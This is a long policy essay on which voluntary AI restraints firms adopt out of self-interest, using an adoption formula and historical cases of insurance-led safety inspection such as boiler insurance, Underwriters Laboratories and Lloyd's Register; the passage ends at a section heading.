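# Which AI restraints firms adopt out of self-interest

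## When a restraint pays for the firm that adopts it

An artificial intelligence (AI) restraint is a limit that a firm places on what its AI systems can do, who may use them, or how fast it builds and releases them. The law requires some restraints, and firms adopt others voluntarily. The question is which voluntary restraints firms adopt because they are profitable, and which they drop or never adopt. A government need not spend much effort compelling restraints that firms adopt out of self-interest, but if self-interest isn't enough, a firm will keep its promise only as long as it is willing to lose money.

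Eight kinds of restraint are at issue:

- Limits on what an agent may do. An agent is an AI system that acts by itself, for instance by sending email or making payments. A shop might let its agent refund up to $50 and send anything larger to an employee.
- Age limits. A chatbot company closes romantic role-play to users under 18.
- Misuse filters. A program screens requests and blocks those for instructions on growing a dangerous virus.
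- Restricted access. A developer sells a model that is good at finding security holes only to security teams it has vetted.
- Protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. The developer keeps them on machines that few employees can reach.
- Outside audits. A developer pays independent testers to look for dangerous behavior.
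- Delayed release. A developer holds back a finished model for three months while testing goes on.
- A pause in training. A developer stops work on a stronger model until its safeguards catch up.

Any deployer can adopt some of these restraints. A deployer is a company that uses or sells products built on a model, often one that someone else trained. Other restraints, such as a pause in training, mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

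"Voluntary" here means that no law or order in force required the restraint when the firm adopted it. The firm may still have been under considerable pressure. A company acts voluntarily in this sense if it adds an age check after a parent sues it, buys an audit because a large customer won't sign without it, or publishes a safety policy while a legislature debates making such policies compulsory. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows that developers may have a profit motive for safety "if the market or fear of costly regulatory action demands it". Customers already win concessions. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses, to keep their sales up. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House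 Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets no penalties. These companies were under no legal order to sign, though they were hardly free of pressure. The source of the pressure matters because a firm that adopts a restraint in response to a threatened law may drop it once the threat has passed.

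### The adoption condition

A firm that cares only about profit adopts a restraint when

s × Δp × L + V > C + D

The left side is what the firm gains and the right side is what it gives up.

- s is the share of the loss that the firm itself bears, from 0 to 1.
- Δp ("delta p") is the fall in the probability of an accident that the restraint brings about.
- L is the size of the loss, counting everyone who suffers it.
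- V is added revenue or insurance savings.
- C is the direct cost of the restraint, such as engineers, testers and computing time.
- D is the business the firm loses to rivals because its product is now slower, later or less capable.

Suppose a restraint costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by four percentage points (Δp = 0.04). It saves society $40 million on average, twice its cost. But a firm that bears 30% of the loss (s = 0.3) saves only $12 million on average, less than the restraint costs. The table shows whether this firm adopts the restraint as the other terms change, and how large s would have to be for it to do so.

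| Situation | Gain to the firm | Cost to the firm | Decision | Adopts if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added revenue, no lost business | $12 million | $20 million | Declines | 0.5 |
| Restraint brings in V = $15 million | $27 million | $20 million | Adopts | 0.125 |
| Rivals also take D = $10 million of business | $27 million | $30 million | Declines | 0.375 |
| Rivals adopt too, so D = 0 | $27 million | $20 million | Adopts | 0.125 |

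The restraint is equally good for society in every row. What changes is who pays and who collects.

The firm acts on its managers' estimate of Δp, which is unreliable for rare disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews research and finds that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to weigh them far too heavily. Managers also hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. A restraint against a once-in-fifty-years accident can therefore look worthless to them even when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

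### Who bears the loss

The size of s depends heavily on who gets hurt. Product harm falls on the firm's own customers, who can sue, complain or stop buying, while third-party harm falls on people who have no dealings with the firm. If a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund rule, the misled customer wants the money back and tells other people, so the agency bears much of the loss. A more reliable chatbot also wins bookings, which raises V. But if a stranger uses the same underlying model to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital can't stop buying from the developer because it never bought anything. To recover its losses, it would probably have to persuade a court that the developer was at fault.

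Competition can push firms to reduce product harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing deployers. Both the developer and the deployers can spend money on safety data, which lowers the cost of the model's mistakes, quickly at first and then more slowly. A deployer whose system makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each deployer generally spends more on safety than would maximize the deployers' combined profit. The developer may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the deployers. The paper covers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. The main version of its analysis also assumes that deployers pay for accidents, which can't be assumed when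 the victims are strangers.

Even for product harm, a restraint pays only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. In the economic models that Trout surveys, the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the level best for society. A certificate or warranty can be worth its price because it gives buyers evidence of safety they could not otherwise see.

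When the harm falls on third parties, V is often close to zero and s depends mostly on the courts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, and gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented to them. The price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to these victims. Liability law exists partly to raise s. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance but concedes that it leaves large gaps. For instance, election misinformation is unlikely to lead to a successful claim, so s stays near zero however much damage it does.

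A firm's wealth also limits how much it gains from a restraint. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose courts would hold the firm in the example liable for the whole $1 billion, but it owns only $300 million. It cannot lose more than it owns, so s is 0.3. If the possible loss rises to $10 billion, the firm still stands to lose only $300 million, so s drops to 0.03. The gain to society from the restraint rises from $40 million to $400 million, but the firm's gain stays at $12 million.

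Studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of this effect, according to Trout, but the simple version leaves out the fact that a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this loss strongly affects how much care a firm takes. If lawsuits are the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take more care than society would want. If the main threat is running out of money, it takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because every dollar spent on precautions brings bankruptcy closer. A start-up running through its investors' cash seems much closer to the second case. To get round the wealth limit, Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after near misses, meaning accidents that the firm can afford to pay for but that could easily have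 been far worse. The weakness, as Weil acknowledges, is that some disasters may happen without a near miss first.

Free riding, or benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for one's own, also lowers the return on a restraint. Suppose a serious accident at any one of five equal AI companies would lead to public anger and new laws against all five, and a restraint at one of them saves the industry $30 million in expected lost business. The company paying for the restraint weighs the cost against only its own $6 million share. The other four get $24 million without paying, and each prefers that to paying for a restraint itself. Safety research has the same problem. Weil observes that one firm can use a safety idea without leaving less of it for others, and that it is hard to keep the idea secret while using it. Markets tend to produce too little of anything with these two properties.

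Rivals matter most through D. In Gan's model, each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on building stronger AI. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the potential gains of all of them, but a developer that arrives earlier has better odds of winning the market. Each developer therefore weighs only its own share of the expected loss it causes against the full advantage of speed. With three developers and Gan's baseline numbers, the race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months. A common rule that set the best pace for the three jointly would stretch it to 69 months. If one developer alone slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

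In Gan's baseline, most of the gap between the two paces comes from the contest for the market. Gan chose the strength of that contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the 18 and 69 months are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. The mechanism itself is hard to dispute. Where D is large, every firm may be willing to accept a restraint as a common rule while none will accept it alone. The clearest candidate is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate.

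### Insurers as regulators

An insurer can alter several of these terms at once. A liability insurer pays the damages that its policyholder owes to others, so once it has sold the policy, it saves money whenever the policyholder avoids an accident. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers therefore already do much of what a safety regulator does, and sometimes do it better than government. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its price by more than the precaution costs, and win customers. An insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk, and may go out of business, while a government agency doesn't pay for its mistakes.

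The Cato Institute's condensed version of their argument describes the tools insurers use, the most basic of which is the premium. A careful policyholder pays less, so the premium works like a tax on expected harm, and each firm can decide whether a precaution is worth the discount. Premiums can even correct free riding. Car owners who install Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, also deter thieves from stealing other people's cars. Too few owners would buy it on their own because they don't receive that wider benefit. Insurers receive much of it because they cover many cars, and they often give a 20 percent discount to owners who install Lojack.

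Insurers also set conditions of cover, such as following a written safety code that is stricter than the law. Product liability insurers review a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and warning labels, and advise on changes. Insurers can refuse to cover a firm, or refuse to pay a policyholder who lied on the application. They also fund safety research, as home insurers did with a facility that simulates hurricanes to test which building methods survive them.

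A price signal does not always improve safety, though. Tomei and colleagues cite commercial property as a success because owners who faced rising premiums put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Some of the same owners also accepted higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. A higher deductible gives the owner more reason to take care, but it mostly changes who pays for damage instead of preventing it as a new roof does.

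Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for the loss, works against all of this. If the firm in the example buys full cover at a flat price, its s falls to zero, and the $12 million that counted in favor of the restraint disappears. The problem is worse when the victims are strangers. People with fire insurance still don't want their houses to burn down, but a company insured against harming others may have no similar reason to prevent the harm. Parsons argues in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* that third-party cover creates forms of moral hazard that are generally absent when people insure against their own losses, and that these add to the uncertainty insurers face.

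In 2022 the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that nearly everything Ben-Shahar and Logue call regulation only limits harm that insurance itself creates. Insurance gives policyholders less reason to be careful, and insurers use inspections and discounts to restore some of that care. The result is less harm than insurance would cause without these measures, but that doesn't show there is less harm than there would be with no insurance at all. Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible, for example, as simply a part of the risk that nobody insured.

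Much of this dispute comes from the choice of baseline. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government agencies and courts, and ask which has better information and incentives. Abraham and Schwarcz compare a world with insurance to a world without it. An insurer could easily outperform a government inspector and still leave its policyholders less careful than they would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz's comparison is therefore the right one for learning whether insurance makes a firm adopt a restraint that it would otherwise refuse.

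The evidence on that comparison is mixed. The Cato Institute version cites workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work, where some studies find that premiums tied to a firm's injury record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. But Trout also cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and research on employment insurers that mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits. The second finding points to a serious weakness, because an insurer pays for liability rather than harm and may pay for a good lawyer when that is cheaper than a good precaution. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) also argues that although each insurer gains when its own customers have fewer accidents, insurers as a group depend on risk and have a long-term interest in its survival. Other scholars dispute this, and it seems the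 weaker objection, since an insurer that let its own losses rise to benefit the industry would bear those losses alone while its competitors shared the benefit.

Trout turns the argument into a two-step test. The first step is to assess how far the firm's incentives were from the ideal before it bought insurance. If the firm already bore the full cost of its accidents and judged them correctly, insurance can only make it less careful. If it was judgment-proof, free-rode, or ignored rare disasters, an insurer has something to correct. The second step is to assess whether the insurer's efforts are strong enough to outweigh the moral hazard its own policy creates. Insurance reduces harm overall only if they are, and Trout calls this a net regulatory effect.

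Several conditions affect the second step. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Clear and strict liability rules leave less to gain from legal maneuvering. Long delays between a careless act and a claim, as with asbestos, break the link between conduct and premium. Competition among insurers can cut either way, since it may push them to work harder or to underprice risk for the sake of market share. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their own policyholders own, have the best record. (*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes one through which frontier developers would insure each other.)

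On this test, the most promising cases are large, rare accidents that hurt third parties, and research on pollution insurance supports this. In the studies that Trout collects, cover for small, frequent pollution helped a little at best and sometimes led firms to pollute more, while cover for catastrophic spills and leaks appeared to reduce harm. Trout does not estimate the size of these effects, so the test can separate more promising cases from less promising ones but can't predict how much safety would improve. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. Trout applies the test to frontier developers and concludes that insurers could do considerable good but probably won't without a legal mandate.

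A numerical example shows the case for a mandate. Suppose the firm that owns $300 million and could owe $1 billion can spend $20 million a year on a restraint that cuts the annual chance of the accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. Full insurance at a fair price costs $50 million a year without the restraint and $10 million with it, so an insured firm saves $40 million by spending $20 million, and adopts the restraint. Without a mandate, the firm would buy neither the insurance nor the restraint, because together they cost $30 million, and without them it expects to lose only $15 million, which is 5 percent of the $300 million it owns.

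## Boiler, fire and electrical insurers

Between 1835 and 1894, Americans in the insurance business found three ways to make money by preventing accidents. New England mill owners began insuring one another and admitted only mills with good fire protection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold boiler inspection and boiler insurance as one product. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical equipment for fire insurers in 1894. Fires and explosions usually destroyed the policyholder's own building, so policyholders had a strong reason to prevent them even before an insurer got involved.

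### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen owned a woolen mill in Rhode Island and spent heavily on protecting it from fire. According to the biographical sketch *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, the mill had a rotary fire pump, copper-riveted hose, and central heating instead of stoves among the machines. Thick beams and heavy plank floors made the building burn slowly, and a fire wall closed off the picker room, where textile fires often started. Allen asked the mill's insurer for a lower premium because of these precautions, but didn't get one. According to Hagley, a business history library, premiums were rising for all mill owners in the depression of 1835, regardless of their fire records.

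In 1835 Allen and other mill owners who shared this approach founded the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. Members paid premiums in advance, and the company returned whatever was left after covering fires and expenses. A fire at one mill therefore cost all the members money, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their mills. One mutual could not bear the loss of an entire factory, so Allen formed a second in 1848 and helped start more around New England. Together they became known as the Factory Mutuals. By 1850 their rates were reportedly about three quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property.

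The companies' executives made the first inspections themselves and later hired engineers to inspect full time. The inspectors' findings about the causes of fires led the mutuals to open a laboratory in 1886, where they tested automatic sprinklers and other equipment. Insurers also mattered to sprinkler sellers, because an insurance discount would repay part of a mill owner's sprinkler costs every year, even if the mill never had a fire. In 1881 a salesman named Parmelee set fire to a test building in Bolton, England. A sprinkler opened after 58 seconds and the fire was nearly out within three minutes, according to Canutesoft's *History of Fire Sprinkler Systems 1881 1888*. Parmelee spent the following months winning over insurance companies.

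The mutuals did not admit mill owners who refused to take precautions. These owners could still run their mills and buy insurance elsewhere, generally at a higher price.

The members had fewer losses than other mills, but inspection was not the only reason. The mutuals admitted only low-risk mills, so their losses would have been lower than average even without inspections. Sprinklers and slow-burning construction also improved over the century. Outside the mutuals, ordinary fire insurance didn't obviously make anyone more careful. The Richmond Fed cites a 1910 estimate that fires cost the United States $500 a minute, or more than $260 million a year. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf blamed private fire insurance, arguing that buying insurance was easier than putting up a fireproof building. His criticism can be right about insurance that charges careful and careless owners the same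 price, even though the mutuals gave owners more reason to prevent fires by insuring only careful ones.

### Boiler inspection with a policy attached

Boiler insurance started in England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester set up an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. In 1859 another company began offering insurance with inspection, and Hartford Steam Boiler brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler and sells an AI policy under its name, says the founders belonged to a discussion club that had debated the idea. They reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have boilers inspected and would also guarantee the quality of the inspection, since the company would have to pay if its inspector passed a bad boiler and it exploded.

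The boiler's owner paid for both insurance and inspection through the premium. An early Hartford policy might cover two boilers for $750 each and the surrounding machinery and buildings for $2,500, a total of $4,000. The annual premium was 1 percent, or $40, at a steam pressure of 80 pounds per square inch, and up to 1.5 percent, or $60, at higher pressures. These figures come from Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written around the company's fiftieth anniversary in 1916. By then, about half of all premium income went to inspection.

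Inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks, leaks, scale (the mineral crust that water leaves behind), and faulty gauges and valves. In 1915 they found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. These included 453 safety valves set to open at too high a pressure and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Over ten years they found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 11 percent of them dangerous.

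Fitch also gives a formula for the premium:

Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

- N is the number of boilers.
- L is an adjustment for the district, since inspectors spend more time traveling where boilers are far apart.
- M is the amount of insurance in thousands of dollars.

The first two terms cover inspection and office costs, and the last two cover accidents. For two boilers insured for $20,000, leaving out the district adjustment, the owner would pay $50 for inspection and overhead, plus $44 for expected losses. Even if inspection had prevented every explosion, the saving on claims would not have covered the $50. Owners of small plants must therefore have wanted the inspection for its own sake. Fitch's explanation is that a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being paid for one. The policy rarely covered the full cost of an explosion, and many early policies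 didn't cover injured workers.

Owners who refused inspection could not get a policy, but in most places they could operate without one. Railways ran most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and these boilers had an especially bad accident record.

It is hard to tell from the explosion figures whether Hartford made boilers safer. In 1869 the company reported that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged in a month, and only slightly, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that Hartford had counted 170 explosions across the country the year before, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The trade manual *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and describes the yearly average as roughly flat over the decade. So twenty years after Hartford's founding, the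 national total was no lower than it had been at the start of the 1880s.

But the number of boilers was growing, and owners were running them at higher pressures. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, estimates that about 100,000 were in service by 1890, when a typical pressure was 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. A flat total of explosions therefore suggests that boilers were becoming safer. With 198 explosions among 100,000 boilers, about one in 500 exploded each year. At that rate, 2,500 average boilers would have had about five explosions a year, or fewer than one every two months, so Hartford's one quiet month in 1869 proves very little.

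Better boilers also explain some of the improvement. Steamboat travel had grown steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, before federal rules took effect. Hartford's customers were also probably more careful than average. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other group, and Fitch partly blames poor care of their boilers.

Fitch's claim that inspection steadily lowered insured losses is plausible, but Fitch was in the business. Locomotive boilers offer a more independent comparison. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, began requiring its approval for their design, construction and inspection. Explosions then fell noticeably, though Fitch had only a year or two of figures. If the fall was real, inspection worked, but the government had to order it because the railways had not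 bought it from an insurer.

### The laws that followed Brockton

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed, broken gas lines and flammable materials fed a fire, and 58 people died. The boiler had been inspected and insured since it was built in 1891, and an inspector had examined its interior less than three months before the explosion and found nothing wrong.

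A crack in a lap joint, where one steel plate overlaps another and rivets hold them together, probably caused the explosion. Such a crack starts on the hidden surface between the plates and can run deep into the metal before any steam leaks out. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, defended the inspector on these grounds. Hartford had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but five experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney placed the moral responsibility on whoever had designed that type of boiler.

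Insurers had known about the danger for years. In 1897 American Machinist reprinted a warning about hidden cracks that Hartford's magazine had already published twice, after an explosion killed a respected Hartford inspector. Yet insurers kept covering lap-joint boilers. One likely reason is competition. By about 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance in the United States, and one that refused a common design would have lost customers to the rest. A legal ban on the design would have applied to every insurer, so none would have lost business to the others.

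Early state laws had done little. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, from 1869, describes the existing supervision as so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing" and calls for compulsory inspection funded by license fees. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules after the Brockton explosion, and the board published its rules in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a code that other states could use. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915, and most states and Canadian provinces later made the code law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

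The code had many opponents. Some boiler makers objected to limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler making, accused ASME of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

Once a state adopted the code, an owner could no longer choose a cheap boiler over a safe one. Explosion figures from after 1915 combine the effects of private inspection, legal design rules and better construction, so they can't show what insurers achieved by themselves. Before the laws, insurers contributed most by finding defects in existing boilers, and were much less successful at getting rid of a bad design.

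### How UL's label became compulsory in practice

UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young engineer who had inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Boston fire insurers had turned down his proposal for a testing laboratory, but two regional insurers' organizations in the Midwest gave modest support. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he started with two employees and $350 worth of equipment above a fire patrol station, and on March 24, 1894, he tested the first item, a non-combustible insulating material.

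The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places UL among several laboratories and institutes that insurers founded and funded to protect both American cities and insurers' profits. Insurers had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings they covered, and testing a type of wire once was far cheaper than inspecting it in every building. But any insurer would benefit from safer wire, whether or not it had paid for the test, so it made sense to fund the laboratory through associations.

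UL tested products that could cause fires, such as wiring, and products that stopped or resisted them, such as extinguishers and fire doors. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. In 1906 it introduced a label for products that passed both its tests and regular follow-up inspections. At first no law required manufacturers to submit their products, but those that refused risked losing sales, because a fire insurer could charge more for a building that contained untested equipment, or decline to cover it.

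Governments and large retailers then came to rely on the label. Insurers had helped to produce the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules that cities and states could adopt as law. Local inspectors enforcing the code had to decide whether equipment was acceptable, and checking for a laboratory's listing was an easy way to do so. Large retailers also began to ask for a safety mark before stocking an electrical product. In the 1970s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began requiring approved equipment in workplaces. Its rules at first named UL and the Factory Mutuals' laboratory as approvers. Since 1988 manufacturers have been able to use any laboratory that OSHA recognizes for their type of product.

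The UL label stopped being voluntary at different times for different products. For circuit breakers, the change came city by city, as inspectors began refusing to pass buildings with unlisted breakers. For much workplace equipment, it came through OSHA rules. No general federal law requires a UL mark on a household toaster even now, though a manufacturer would struggle to get one into a large store without some recognized mark. A rival laboratory's mark often satisfies the law too, so governments made testing compulsory rather than UL's mark specifically.

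UL's effect on fires is even harder to isolate than Hartford's effect on explosions. Electricity spread to millions of buildings in the same decades that wiring rules, materials and fire departments improved. No comparable group of cities went without tested equipment long enough to show what would have happened otherwise.

### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit carries too much, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL's calibration tests check that a breaker carries its rated current without tripping, and that it trips within a set time when the current goes higher. The Stab-Lok breakers made by Federal Pacific Electric carried UL's mark, and builders installed them in millions of American homes.

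The deception came to light because Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. In June 1980 Reliance told the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. That month it also sued over the purchase, alleging years of deception in getting UL's approval and demanding $345 million or the reversal of the sale. Reliance stopped shipping the breakers around July 5, but nobody recalled the stock that suppliers already held, according to *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a chronology on an electricians' forum. LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018) reports that Reliance acknowledged in a 1982 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's mark through "deceptive and improper practices".

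The regulator's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests, but did not show whether they were dangerous in a home. Reliance argued that the breakers would trip reliably at most levels of overload, and that where they might not, the current was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. The commission's staff had too little data to accept or reject this. Collecting enough would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's budget for the year was $34 million. CPSC (1983) announced that it was closing the two-year investigation because the available data did not establish a serious risk. In 2011 the agency added a note to the announcement, warning readers that it had never decided whether the breakers were safe.

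A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific Electric had violated the state's Consumer Fraud Act by cheating in its tests to obtain UL approval, according to the court's notice to homeowners, reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. Homeowners might be able to claim three times the cost of replacing their breakers. But the deadline for claims was April 2005, almost 25 years after shipments stopped, and the American Society of Home Inspectors expected only a few people to collect (*New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud*, 2005). Claimants had to prove, among other things, that they were the original owners of the equipment.

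Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who spent years testing the breakers, went further than the regulator and considers them a fire hazard. In *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2017), he estimates the deaths and injuries they cause each year and writes that evidence from the lawsuit showed Federal Pacific had cheated for most of the years it made them. In a 2024 revision, he still described them as present in millions of homes. The court's finding and the regulator's indecision are compatible, because the court ruled on how the company got the mark and the regulator was trying to measure the fire risk.

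UL's mark was therefore worthless as evidence for these products, apparently for many years. Homeowners could hardly have noticed, since a breaker that won't trip looks like one that will. Reliance had a better chance of finding out because it owned the company's records, and it had good reason to speak up because it might recover hundreds of millions of dollars from the seller.

### Who pays UL now, and what it certifies in AI

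Fire insurers' organizations helped pay for UL's start, but its customers now include the manufacturers whose products it tests. As UL took on cash registers, vacuum cleaners and other appliances, it began working directly with their makers to speed up approval, according to *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now?* (Fernando, 2015). Fernando, a UL engineer, writes that UL now often works with manufacturers from the blueprint stage. This makes it easier to design a safe product, but it also makes the manufacturers UL inspects into customers it would like to keep.

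In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which went public in 2024 at a valuation of about $7 billion. Separate nonprofits handle research and standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies a weakness in AI assurance services: the firms checking a system do not lose money in proportion to the risk if they get it wrong. Insurers do lose money this way, and they paid for UL's tests in its early years.

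UL Solutions launched a certification service for AI products in the fall of 2025. The service is based on UL 3115, which UL published on October 31, 2025 as an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that it can revise faster than a full standard. The criteria include robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness, security and transparency. A product that meets them may carry the UL mark, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certifications, for an energy management system from Qcells and for Omniconn Platform 4.0.

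These are products that contain AI, not frontier models. Each certificate applies to one version in one use, and the company expects to recertify products as they change. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone explains that the company currently does all of this work by reviewing documents the customer supplies, without physical testing. A careful review could still catch a missing safeguard or a product that nobody monitors after sale. But Federal Pacific managed to cheat on physical tests, and a dishonest company would probably find it easier to mislead a reviewer who only reads its documents.

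### Why these standards spread

Boiler losses were frequent and easy to detect. There were 170 explosions in 1880, almost one every two days. Fitch describes boilers that flew half a mile or more, and owners learned of explosions without needing a lawsuit to reveal them. With that many accidents, an insurer could learn fairly quickly that power boilers cost it more than heating boilers, and charge more to insure them.

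Tests were also cheap compared with the losses. Under Fitch's formula, the charge for a year of inspection and overhead was $25 per boiler. The Brockton disaster destroyed about $250,000 of property, enough to pay that charge for 10,000 boilers, not counting the deaths. Inspectors needed only ordinary skills and instruments to find most of the common defects. The hidden lap-joint crack was an exception, and insurers did not solve that problem by charging more or inspecting more often.

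Those who paid for prevention kept much of the saving. A boiler insurer kept what it would have paid out on each explosion it prevented. Factory mutuals returned the saving to the mill owners. When fire insurers paid for UL's tests, they gained from every fire that a better product prevented. Today, a manufacturer that pays for a UL mark gets a product it can sell, but most of the saving from fewer fires goes to its customers and their insurers.

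## Ship surveys, pollution audits and crash tests, and who pays the inspector

A manufacturer that dislikes a result from Underwriters Laboratories can take its next product to another laboratory. Shipowners and factories can often switch inspectors too, which gives inspectors who want their business a reason to be lenient. The people who rely on the inspector's report, such as insurers, regulators and neighbors, usually don't help choose the inspector. In ship inspection, insurers paid the inspectors at first, and shipowners objected.

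### Two rival registers of ships

In 1760 a group that met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London founded a society to rate ships. It later became Lloyd's Register, which is separate from the Lloyd's insurance market that grew out of the same coffee house. Most of the society's committee were underwriters, who insured ships and cargoes. To price a voyage, an underwriter had to inspect the ship or trust somebody else's description. The society sent surveyors to do the inspections. They gave the hull a letter and the equipment a number, and the best ships were rated "A1".

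The society did not charge for surveys. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Technical staff of Lloyd's Register*, it paid its surveyors, mostly people such as retired sea captains, out of subscriptions to the register, so they had little reason to grade a ship too generously. But the underwriters treated the register as their own property, as the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes, and fined subscribers who showed it to outsiders. An owner could therefore lose business because of a bad grade without ever seeing the grade.

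Under grading rules the society adopted in 1797, a ship built in London could stay in the first class for 13 years, but an identical ship built in another British port could stay for only eight. More than 40 percent of that year's new ships came from those other ports. Owners also resented losing the top grade after a fixed period however well they maintained the ship, according to AIM25, a catalog of London archives. The underwriters wanted a quick guide to risk, and it was easy to check a ship's age and where it was built. Since the surveyors were not necessarily experts and had no clear written standards, a fixed term may also have seemed safer than relying on their judgment.

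In 1799 shipowners published their own register, the Red Book, to compete with the underwriters' Green Book. They complained in its preface that the underwriters had changed the rules "without consulting the Subscribers at large". The Red Book had 125 subscribers in 1800, compared with 233 for the Green Book, but within a year it listed more ships.

Competition did not make the grades more accurate. Most ships appeared in both books, and readers suspected both societies of grading for political reasons. They also complained that standards varied from port to port and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book had 75. The underwriters had £1,000 left, and the shipowners were spending their own money to keep the Red Book going.

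The two societies merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new register attracted 721 subscribers at three guineas a year, less than a third of the Green Book's price. The merger gave owners a share of control and every port the same rules. Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lloyd's Register Archive* that the new system still graded ships partly by age, so it did not fully meet the owners' complaint about age. They also analyzed 901,081 register entries from 1809 to 1881 and found several shifts in the distribution of grades, but have not yet established what caused them or whether ships became safer.

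After the merger, most of the Register's revenue began to come from surveys sold to shipowners, according to a short history by Codie, though this is hard to verify because the finance committee's records no longer exist. The Register could still be strict with the owners. In 1874 it required a minimum freeboard, the height of the deck above the waterline, which limited how much cargo a ship could carry. It suspended one steamer's classification, and the owners sued in 1878 and lost. Owners who disliked the rule had few good alternatives. By 1888 the Register classed 58 percent of the world's shipping capacity, and it had recently taken over a rival in Liverpool.

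### Shipowners who can change inspectors

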